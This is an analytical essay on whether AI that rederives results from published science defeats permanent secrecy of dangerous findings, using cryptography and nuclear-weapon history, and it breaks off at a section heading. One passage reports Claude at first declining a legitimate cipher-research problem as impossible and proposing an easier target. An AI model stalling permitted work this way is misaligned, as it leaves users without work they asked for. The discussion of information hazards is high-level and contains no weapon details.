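# Whether AI systems that rederive results from first principles make permanent containment impossible

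## What does it mean to contain a dangerous finding?

Scientists and governments sometimes contain a finding they judge too dangerous to publish by classifying it, leaving crucial details out of a paper, or agreeing among themselves to stay silent. This secrecy can fail if someone steals or leaks the finding, or if someone else works it out. AI mainly affects the second risk. If an AI system can derive the withheld result from published science, restricting access to the original notes protects less than it used to, and it is doubtful that such a finding can stay secret permanently.

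Containing a finding means keeping everyone outside a small authorised group from knowing or using it. The containment is permanent if the group intends it to last indefinitely. The public record is all the published papers, data, software and textbooks that anyone can consult. Rederivation means reaching a withheld finding from the public record, without access to the finding itself. For example, a chemist who repeats a secret calculation from textbook equations has rederived its result, but one who photographs the secret notebook has not.

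A finding can be widely known and still be hard to use. The general idea of a fission bomb has been public since 1945, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, largely because a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Containment depends on secrecy alone only when there is no such physical obstacle.

### Delay, restriction, suppression

People who want to contain a finding may have different aims, the most modest of which is delay. In 2013, researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because, they said, no antitoxin against it existed yet. That reason would no longer hold once a treatment was ready. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) uses the case to show that even a delay has drawbacks. Withholding the sequence shut out most of the groups that might have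 developed a treatment, and when other laboratories got samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

Restriction means accepting that some people will have the finding and trying to keep them few and accountable. Nuclear arms control works roughly this way. Each additional state with the weapons makes matters worse but does not cause the arrangement to collapse.

Permanent suppression is a far more demanding goal than delay, because no outsider may ever get the finding. A secret that comes out after twenty years has failed as suppression, though it may have fully served its purpose if the aim was delay. An argument that secrecy is worthwhile because it delays a finding by a decade therefore does not support permanent containment, and proof that permanent containment must fail would be no reason to give up on a decade's delay.

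### The gap that secrecy exploits

Secrecy protects a finding only to the extent that outsiders could not work it out with an effort they would consider worthwhile. If a competent student could reach the finding in an afternoon, secrecy protects nothing. If reaching it would take a team of specialists ten years, secrecy keeps it from nearly everyone who lacks such a team, and from those who have one but would rather use it for something else.

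How much protection containment gives depends on who the outsiders are. Lewis and colleagues argue that publishing an easily discovered hazard may do little harm when the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, because they probably know it already or soon will. When the likely misusers are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy insight can be risky, since many of them would never have discovered it alone. The same paper measures the danger of a piece of information against what is already widely available. When a harmful project needs several pieces, the one that is hardest to discover matters most, and it may be practical know-how instead of an experimental result. The danger can also grow after publication has stopped, if a technique that the project relies on becomes cheap, so a secret can lose its protective value without leaking.

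A dangerous finding can also involve several secrets. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes the hazard of specific data, such as a weapon blueprint, from the hazard of a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. A third hazard is drawing attention to one especially potent possibility among countless harmless or useless ones, even if it is already in print. Sometimes it is enough to learn that something can be done. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed no blueprint, but it showed physicists that an atomic bomb would work.

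An adversary who notices an effort to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable, which makes late attempts at secrecy awkward. For example, when scientists and officials argued in public over whether to publish certain results on avian influenza, the argument may have drawn more readers to those results than quiet publication would have.

### Leaks and rederivation

A secret can leak when an employee talks, a spy photographs a document, or an intruder gets into a server. The holder can defend against leaks by vetting staff, encrypting files, dividing the work so that few people see the whole, and prosecuting those who talk. None of these measures prevents rederivation, in which someone reaches the same finding without copying it, possibly without knowing that it was secret.

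Leaks and independent rediscovery often happen in parallel. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb by 1949. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) cites an estimate that, without them, the Soviet project would still have succeeded within another year or two. If that is right, perfect security at Los Alamos would have delayed the Soviet bomb only briefly.

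Bostrom's paper contains a thought experiment that separates the two routes more clearly. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Bostrom supposes that anyone could have used it to set off a nuclear explosion with a few everyday materials. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but few colleagues would stop publishing unless he told them why, and explaining would spread the secret. Bostrom then supposes that the government is willing to close every university physics department. Some of the expelled physicists would guess the reason, and careless or disgruntled staff in the remaining laboratories would leak information. Even if nothing leaked in the United States, scientists abroad would discover the idea independently. Bostrom concludes that censorship is "at best a stopgap measure".

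The story shows why better guards would not block the second route. But the case is invented, and it uses an insight that was within easy reach of the physics of the day, so we can't conclude from it that every secret is as exposed.

The law has mostly covered leaks, or findings that reach an official. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can block a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet, but an inventor who never applies for a patent escapes the rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 goes further and treats all information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, until officials release it. In principle this covers a private citizen who works out a design at home, but it is unclear whether anyone could enforce it against such a person before the design spread.

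A hint falls between a full leak and a fully independent rederivation. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that the American weapon designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee of a way to make a bomb so simple that Taylor would not describe it. A physicist named Peter Zimmerman read the interview and then produced a design. Taylor had withheld the method, but he had revealed that a simple one existed and had said in general terms what a crude bomb would need.

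A holder can sometimes detect a leak from a missing file or a suspicious login. Rederivation leaves the holder no such evidence, so the holder may go on guarding a finding that others already have. Outside observers, in turn, may never learn of successful containment. Bostrom writes that scientists' known attempts to censor themselves look half-hearted and ineffectual, but adds that a truly successful suppression might never become public. The cases available for study therefore overrepresent failures by an unknown amount.

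### Why anyone would want a secret to last for ever

Most dangerous information does not call for permanent secrecy. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition covers film spoilers and trade secrets as well as pathogen genomes. He argues that in many cases the best response is to do nothing, because the benefits of openness are so large.

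The case for permanent containment rests on the most dangerous findings. Bostrom's later paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, it claims that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly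 for it. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

A vulnerability of this sort opens with the discovery and closes when an affordable defence arrives. If a defence is coming, a delay will do. If no defence is possible, the world stays vulnerable for as long as the knowledge survives, and only permanent containment of the knowledge, or some equally lasting control over the people who have it, would help. (Bostrom himself puts his weight on policing and global governance, and lists stopping the spread of information among the measures that offer no general solution.)

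The worst case is what the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, calls a "recipe for ruin", a catastrophic technology that is simple and easy to make. He imagines that a person might need only the right knowledge to make one, in which case there would be no scarce material to guard and no large factory for a satellite to spot. Nielsen also doubts that steering research towards good ends would avoid such recipes, because deep understanding serves both good and bad ends. Relativity and quantum mechanics, for example, led to the transistor and to the hydrogen bomb. Societies have usually let innovation proceed and repaired the damage afterwards, as they did with the ozone layer, and he does not see how that approach could work for a weapon of this kind that any individual can build.

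Nobody knows whether recipes for ruin exist, and none has been found so far. Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He notes that no ordinary test could decide between the two because they concern all possible future technologies.

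One argument for the friendly view is that if ruin were easy, it would already have happened by chance and no one would be here to discuss it. Nielsen answers that random processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands how matter behaves knows where to look. He also sketches a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and plains of magnesium dust. Fire would be unknown there and would seem absurd until somebody understood the chemistry, after which starting a planet-wide blaze would be trivial. Nielsen made only rough checks that such a planet would burn. Even if it would, the example shows little about the odds on Earth, except that never having noticed a danger is weak evidence against it.

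### What AI adds

Current AI models learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and other data and store them in numerical parameters called weights. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, so more computing time can improve its answers to hard problems. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, for instance by searching the literature and then writing and running code. One operator can run thousands of agents at once.

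Developers of most leading models keep the weights private and sell access, which lets them watch for misuse and refuse requests. They can also offer a restricted model, deliberately built or operated to lack or withhold certain knowledge or abilities. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The developer cannot recall the model afterwards, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily.

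By December 2026, AI systems were doing original research, including solving mathematical problems that the best human specialists had failed to solve. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, mathematicians at OpenAI announced on 8 September that 10,000 autonomous agents under their direction had found a singularity, or "blowup", in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents ran on a model that the public could not use.

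In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) expects that AI which speeds up science could rapidly uncover recipes for ruin that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or would never have found. He holds that once such systems exist, no one can put an "impermeable barrier" around the understanding of reality. He is writing about machines that outperform humans at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. The Navier–Stokes result required much less. That problem was derivation-bound, meaning that the public record already settled the answer and only reasoning and computation were missing. A data-bound finding needs new observations or experiments, so reasoning alone cannot produce it, however fast.

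## Why would cheap rederivation defeat secrecy?

An outsider who wants a derivation-bound finding lacks only the reasoning, and AI companies now sell reasoning. The argument that this defeats permanent secrecy has five premises:

1. The public record settles the finding.
2. AI can derive the finding from that record, at a cost that keeps falling.
3. Many actors will have AI that can do this.
4. One success is enough to defeat the purpose of the secret.
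5. No other barrier stands between knowing the finding and using it.

If all five premises hold, secrecy can delay outsiders' use of the finding but cannot prevent it permanently. The argument applies to one finding at a time, so a premise may be true of a cipher but false of a virus.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an older version of this argument about human scientists. His *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter from the McCarthy years, held that the spread of any scientific secret is "merely a matter of time", and that a decade is a long time for one to last. Scientists can rediscover the secret by studying nature, which nobody can classify. Wiener had seen this on his own side during the war, when three secret projects that could not share results each had to solve the same equation. He also thought a secret guarded by human integrity is never as safe as one guarded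 by "the difficulties of scientific discovery itself". Cheap AI reasoning reduces those difficulties. But Wiener was thinking of rival powers with laboratories, and his worry extends to small groups only if costs fall and AI is widespread.

### What survives when a premise fails

The first premise fails for findings that depend on new data. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, concedes that science is "not merely deduced from first principles" and depends on facts that someone must observe, sometimes over long periods. He expects robots to ease these bottlenecks but not remove them all. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise expects in *AI in 2030* that the physical side of research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital side by 2030. If so, AI shortens the time a finding stays secret by speeding up the thinking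 around the experiments, but the finding can stay secret until somebody runs them.

AI can still learn a great deal from existing data. Some sceptics say that AI merely assembles what is already in the literature, and Nielsen answers that this is much of what an outstanding scientist does. He points to AlphaFold and similar systems, which learned from public data and outdid the best human scientists working on proteins. But AlphaFold depended on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring and publishing.

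If the data exist but AI cannot derive the finding from them, outsiders must still wait for a person to do it. If AI can derive it, but only at a price that stays very high, few besides governments and large companies can afford to, so permanent suppression has failed but restriction may still work.

The number of actors with capable AI matters separately from the price. If only three companies own systems that could derive the finding, it stays secret as long as all three refuse to derive it, or keep quiet if they do, and containing it means controlling those systems. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, doubts that so few would hold them for long. He notes that GPT-3 took a large team and budget, and that within a few years small open-source groups were getting better results with modest ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates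 of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. That estimate is based on benchmark scores, and companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves, as OpenAI did with the one behind the Navier–Stokes result, so small groups may be further behind the best systems than it suggests.

One successful rederivation defeats secrecy by definition if the aim is that no outsider should ever know, but whether one is enough is less obvious if the aim is to prevent harm. The outsider who succeeds may be a careful researcher who tells nobody, or the finding may be dangerous only in the hands of many people. Each success then adds some risk, so keeping the number small is still worthwhile. The claim that one success is enough is strongest for a recipe for ruin, which a single person could use. In a 2023 essay, Nielsen makes the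 corresponding point about superintelligent systems (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks): making one safe is no help unless people make all of them safe, "ever".

When secrecy fails, another barrier can still keep people from using the knowledge, as nuclear weapons show. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a bomb from the designs that Ted Taylor's remarks prompted. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) attributes this to the shortage of fissile material, which the nuclear states still control fairly well.

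Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that, although an AI system might design something terrible, people can be protected through controls over synthesis equipment, screening of genetic orders, and police and intelligence work, all with AI's help. He doubts that institutions can adapt fast enough if AI improves abruptly. Even if they can, the reply doesn't support secrecy, because these measures protect people after the secret is out.

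### Why useful AI would also find dangerous results

Nielsen's main objection to the idea of building AI that makes only beneficial discoveries is that deep understanding of nature is dual-use, serving both good and bad ends. He makes the same objection to steering research in general. *Which Future?* gives the example of gene therapies that use viruses. To make them work safely, researchers must learn to control how a virus spreads and how the immune system responds to it, and someone who can improve these properties can often make them worse. His 2024 essay quotes John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can separate them.

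Nielsen concludes that alignment, making AI do what its developers or users intend, does not remove the problem. An aligned system that seeks the truth would still uncover dangerous truths along with useful ones. It could refuse to reveal them, but somebody has to decide which truths to withhold, and armed forces or open-source groups may decide differently from a company with a consumer product. He also argues that understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal set by nature, while restrictions depend on social agreement, which shifts. He therefore expects unrestricted systems to be much easier to build than aligned ones.

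If Nielsen is right, many actors will become able to derive dangerous findings because they want the medicines and materials that come with that ability. But we can't tell from his argument whether the public record settles any particular finding. He also cautions that the idea of turning a control the other way is a heuristic and does not directly cover nuclear weapons, which depend on a runaway chain reaction. He considers whether deeper understanding brings more good than harm to be an empirical question about the universe we happen to live in.

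### How fast the cost falls

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

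If a cost C falls by a factor of k every year, it reaches a budget B after ln(C/B) / ln(k) years. Finding an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, cost roughly $100,000 in model usage, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). If costs fell 13-fold a year, a derivation at that price would cost $1,000 after ln(100) / ln(13), or about 1.8 years. A $100 million derivation would fall to $100,000 in about 2.7 years.

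These dates depend heavily on which price one measures. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of matching a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on a harder one. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found much slower declines for 2025 and 2026 in the posted prices of more than 3,000 models. The price of a given model fell by about a tenth a year, and the price adjusted for quality roughly halved. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models use more tokens (the small units of text that providers charge for), and token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

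| Price measured | Fall per year | Time for $100,000 to become $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, newly reached | 75-fold | 1.1 years |
| Benchmark score, average | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Benchmark score, two years on | 4.7-fold | 3.0 years |
| Market price, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 6.3 years |
| Market price of the same model | 1.1-fold | 46 years |
| Completed task | none | never, at that rate |

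Someone trying to rederive a secret can choose the cheapest model that is good enough, which is a reason to use the benchmark figures, but they also need a finished result, which is a reason to use the price per completed task. Zhu gives a further reason for caution. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for possible contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, hardly changed the ranking of the models but shifted the yearly rate by an amount equal to two-thirds of the quality-adjusted fall. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy.

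The benchmark trend describes how quickly a task becomes cheap once AI can do it. If no system can yet derive a finding, the formula has no starting price, and the trend does not predict when a system will first derive it.

A benchmark also comes with an answer key, but a discoverer has to check whether the result is right. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers who were not cryptographers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the method was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, calls checking the bottleneck, because models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. An attack on a cipher is easy to check if it comes as code that someone can run, but a claim about a physical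 process may need an experiment, and experiments and experts' time don't get 13 times cheaper every year.

For permanent containment, however, the exact rate matters less than it seems. If the price halved every year, the $100,000 derivation would cost $1,000 in under seven years, which is a short time for a secret meant to last indefinitely, and many organisations can already afford $100,000. The rate matters most for derivations that no one can afford now, because those secrets could stay protected for good if the price stopped falling.

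### What it is worth to know that an answer exists

An AI system that can easily rederive results is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Nielsen expects almost all possible technologies to remain uninvented, however long people explore, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially. A secret finding could likewise remain unknown to outsiders if none of them had a reason to search in the right place.

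Cheap rederivation would defeat secrecy because an outsider who knows that a finding exists can skip much of the search. Wiener wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent" of the way there. He thought the one atomic secret the United States might have kept was that a bomb was possible. The percentage is a figure of speech, and the saving can be even larger. Suppose that one promising question in twenty has an answer, and that a thorough search on any one of them costs $5,000. The first discoverer will spend an average of $100,000 per success, most of it on dead ends. An outsider who knows which question has the answer spends $5,000, or less if a hint about the method rules out some approaches.

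The first discoverer may also give up too soon, since a search that needs another week looks much like one that will never succeed. In the AES work, Claude at first would not work on the problem, claiming that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. A researcher told it that models tend not to try when they think a problem is impossible, and later turned down its proposal to switch to an easier cipher. The researcher did not know that a better attack existed, although a long line of papers had improved on earlier attacks. Someone who knew that one existed would have had much better reason to insist.

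A group that wants to keep outsiders' searches expensive should therefore hide the existence of the finding as well as its content. This protection also weakens as costs fall. If costs fall 13-fold a year, searching all twenty questions would cost $5,000 after about 14 months, the same as searching the right one today.

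## How long did secret results last before others worked them out?

People rederived secret results long before AI could help, and several cases have reliable dates. The gap between a secret result and an independent one includes any time before an outsider tried and the time the work then took. AI could shorten both. The cases also differ in how much the later party already knew, and sometimes they knew that an answer existed.

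### Two secrets from cryptography

Cryptography offers the clearest cases, because a mathematician can reach its results without a laboratory. Until the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps a related key private for decrypting them, so the two people don't need to share a secret first.

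James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proved in January 1970 that such a scheme was possible in principle. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, had thought it obviously impossible, so nobody had a reason to look for one. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report proposing that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the two callers shared no secret. Once Ellis asked whether ordinary encryption could do the same, the proof took him a few minutes.

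Ellis's proof relied on impossibly large tables, and finding a practical method took GCHQ almost four years. In Cocks's *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973), the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can encrypt with the product, but decrypting requires the two primes, which are very hard to recover from it. Two months later, Williamson's *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974) described another method, based on raising numbers to secret powers.

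Whitfield Diffie, at Stanford University, reached the general idea in May 1975, more than five years after Ellis. He had been thinking about secure telephone calls since 1965. In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, Diffie (1988) explains that he combined two existing techniques. One identifies friendly aircraft by sending a radar challenge and checking the coded reply, and the other protects stored passwords with functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had proposed a different solution to the key problem for a course in autumn 1974, but his teacher could not understand it.

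Practical methods followed quickly. Diffie's colleague Martin Hellman found one in May 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT wrote up another in April 1977, nearly three and a half years after Cocks. Ellis regards the MIT method as essentially the same as Cocks's. Hellman's is almost identical to a simpler scheme that Williamson had thought of earlier but did not write up until August 1976, three months after Hellman's discovery.

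There is no sign that any of the outsiders knew of GCHQ's work, but they had other hints. In March 1975 the US government announced a proposed encryption standard, DES, without explaining how its designers had arrived at it. Hellman says in Communications of the ACM's *Q&A* that he and Diffie came to believe the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted a cipher that protected Americans but that the agency could still break when it was used abroad. That suggested to them the value of a cipher with a hidden trapdoor, and Hellman says public-key cryptography was "a small step from there". The MIT group had more to go on because Diffie and Hellman had already published the general idea.

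The people who held the secret underestimated how close the outsiders were. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history published by the NSA, reports that Ellis wrote in July 1976 that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work. Hellman had found a method two months before. By October an NSA memo had concluded that the secret was lost, yet GCHQ did not admit to its own discovery until 1997. Diffie has accepted that GCHQ made the discovery independently, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

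DES itself concealed a secret that lasted about three times as long. The cipher scrambles each block of a message in 16 rounds, mixing in parts of a secret key at every round, so an attacker who tries to trace one message through it soon gets lost. Differential cryptanalysis traces the difference between two messages instead. If a and b are the same portion of each message and k is the part of the key that the cipher adds to both, then

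(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit. The key has dropped out. The lookup tables in DES turn certain input differences into certain output differences more often than chance would, so an attacker who can have enough chosen pairs encrypted can work back to the key.

The IBM team that designed DES knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. Coppersmith, a member of the team, says in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that they chose the cipher's tables to resist it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because the technique worked against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the technique in 1988 and described it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* in July 1990. Coppersmith notes that Bert den Boer had used some of the ideas in 1988 and that Sean Murphy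 also published the method in 1990.

It isn't clear why this secret lasted 14 to 16 years when public-key cryptography lasted about five. The full DES algorithm had been public since the 1970s, so outsiders had what they needed. But few academics worked on ciphers at first, and IBM had hardened DES, the most obvious target. A full attack on it needs about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, which Coppersmith considers infeasible. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, say that the Japanese cipher FEAL prompted the first version of their attack. FEAL lacked the same protection, so the technique produced results much sooner there.

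### Weapons on paper

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. Livermore called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would get the bomb next. According to declassified records released by the National Security Archive (2025), the team could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information. A committee monitored the team and communicated with it only in writing, so that facial expressions could not influence the work.

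The team finished a design in 1966, after about three person-years of work. A Livermore weapons designer later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion. Nobody built the device, and its April 1967 test was hypothetical. The design was detailed enough for a machine shop to make the device, but the report estimated that plants to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run. The experiment showed that a small team could rederive the design, but it didn't make the plutonium any easier to obtain.

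The Livermore design came some 21 years after the first American bombs, but most of that time had passed before the laboratory set the task, and the work took under three years. The team could have finished much sooner with a simpler design, which they passed over partly because it was less interesting. They also had advantages that the wartime scientists lacked, including two decades of published physics and, in their own words, "knowing that a bomb could be built". When an audience asked whether any three physicists could have done it, a Livermore official suggested not, and ranked these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

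The team saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. Even so, five states had hydrogen bombs within 18 years of the secret report that made large ones practical. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam wrote that report in March 1951, according to Atomic Archive's *Soviet Atomic Test Accelerates U.S. Efforts*. The physicist Hans Bethe called the central idea "a stroke of genius" outside the normal development of ideas. But several Soviet physicists had it three years later, as Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* points out. (The Soviet Union had already tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, put its yield at almost half a megaton, but it used a different design.)

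Either Bethe overestimated how rare the idea was or the Soviet physicists had help. The historian David Holloway weighed four explanations in a talk reported by the Harvard Gazette (2009). He found independent discovery persuasive and thought it possible that earlier material from the spy Klaus Fuchs had helped to inspire the idea. He saw no real evidence of another spy, and he rejected the theory that Soviet scientists had worked out the secret from the fallout of the first American test. Hirsch and Mathews, in an article on the website of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), argue that the fallout may well have revealed it. Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* reports that Bethe instantly agreed that fallout could have alerted the Soviets, while Carson Mark, his successor at Los Alamos, doubted it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, said he was not sure where the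 idea had come from but thought it was independent.

Hirsch and Mathews found that British scientists learned the key to the hydrogen bomb's design from debris that the United States had given them from a 1955 Soviet test. That is closer to a leak than to rederivation, since the debris came from a working bomb. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and France in 1968. Whatever else they knew, both started out knowing that such weapons worked, which the American team did not know in 1951.

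In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with no weapons background, wrote an article for *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, using public sources and interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees. The government sued to stop publication under the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government conceded the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time. A judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject by another amateur, Charles Hansen, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

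The government itself argued that Morland had assembled a secret from public information, though his interviews may have given him hints, and an explanation of how a weapon works is far from a design that someone could build. Zhang and Henderson also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a fission bomb on paper from public information in 1976. The government then classified his work.

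| Finding | Secret result | Later result | Gap | What the later party had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | Autumn 1974 (Merkle), May 1975 (Diffie) | About 5 years | Published techniques, suspicions about DES |
| Encryption with two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years | The published idea of public-key cryptography |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1988–1990 | 14–16 years | Full design of DES, weaker ciphers to practise on |
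| Fission bomb design | 1945 | 1966 (Livermore) | 21 years, under 3 of them spent working | Proof that it worked, 20 years of literature |
| Hydrogen bomb design | March 1951 | 1954 (Soviet Union) | 3 years | The American test, perhaps fallout or espionage |
| Hydrogen bomb principle | March 1951 | 1979 (Morland) | 28 years | Five states' success, interviews with insiders |

### How often people discover the same thing

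Long before these cases, sociologists had noticed that discoveries tend to be made more than once. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that once a culture has the necessary ingredients, someone is likely to combine them. In 1961, Robert Merton went further and proposed that multiple discovery is the normal pattern. On this view, many discoveries have only one recorded discoverer because others gave up when they saw the result in print.

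Secret results are a good test of Merton's idea, because outsiders who don't know of a result have no reason to give up. Diffie, Merkle, Biham and Shamir all kept going and rediscovered secret results. Merkle and Hellman also published a scheme based on a problem about packing a knapsack, which Ellis says nobody inside the closed community had anticipated. The scheme later proved weak, but it shows that a group of specialists can miss an idea that others find while working on the same problem.

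A long list of multiple discoveries also doesn't rule out many discoveries that nobody would repeat. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in 1963 by imagining an orchard where 1,000 blindfolded men each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. About 264 apples will have two or more hands on them, but about 368 will have exactly one, and another 368 will have none. Real researchers crowd around problems that look important, so this model probably understates how often they duplicate each other's discoveries on those problems and overstates it for obscure ones.

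### The secrets missing from the record

The cases in the table came to light largely because others had already worked out the secrets. Ellis writes that cryptographers normally get permission to reveal a secret only once there is clearly nothing more to gain from keeping it. Rediscovery is one of the main ways that happens. According to Biham and Shamir, the IBM team kept quiet about its attack until the two of them published it. When they asked Coppersmith whether it was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, he would not say. If the team did have a stronger one that nobody has found since, it belongs in the table with a gap of more than 50 years.

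Studying only the secrets that have come out can make secrets seem much shorter-lived than they are. Suppose every secret has a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year, meaning that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that a finding still contained will leak or that someone will rederive it. The average secret then lasts 50 years. A historian who studies secrets that all began 50 years ago, but can see only those that have come out, will find nearly two-thirds of them, with an average life of about 21 years. Secrets with a hazard rate close to zero would hardly appear in such a sample.

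The measured gap can also be too long, because whoever rederives a secret may keep quiet about it. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler, whom Bomgardner quotes, wrote of ideas "which formerly were known (as we suppose) only to us". Another country's agency could have had public-key cryptography in 1971 without GCHQ ever finding out, in which case the true gap was much shorter than five years.

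The holder of a secret can't always tell how others learned it. In *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin describes inventing an attack on the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. He withheld his paper on it for years, sharing it only with trusted colleagues and a security response centre. When criminals began using the attack, he did not know whether a colleague had been careless, someone had stolen the paper, or the criminals had worked it out themselves. He concluded that keeping quiet had mostly delayed the defences.

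The weapons cases are weaker evidence about rederivation from the public record alone, because the people who worked out the results had hints. Sometimes the secrecy itself was a hint. Bellovin recalls that when American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940, the gap in the journals convinced the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov that a bomb project was under way, and he told Stalin. The two cryptography cases are less open to this objection. Diffie had suspicions about DES, but nobody had told him that public-key cryptography was possible, and most experts who had considered it thought it was not.

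A fairer estimate would start from a list of secrets chosen without regard to whether outsiders later worked them out, and then check which ones they had. Scheduled declassification comes closest to such a list. In *Front doors and strong locks*, GCHQ's director Hannigan (2016) released two papers that Ellis had written in 1970. One was the proof that Diffie had matched in five years. The other dealt with encrypting analogue signals, which Hannigan described as a direction that cryptography never took. That paper's result may have stayed secret for all 46 years, but communications were going digital, and outsiders had little reason to look for it.

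## Have AI systems separately reached the same unpublished results?

People rederived GCHQ's and IBM's secrets between three and sixteen years after the original discoveries. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems several times reached results that others had already found but not published, in some cases perhaps only days or weeks later. These matches are stronger evidence of rederivation if the later system worked from the public record alone than if it also had a hint.

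### Two proofs a day apart

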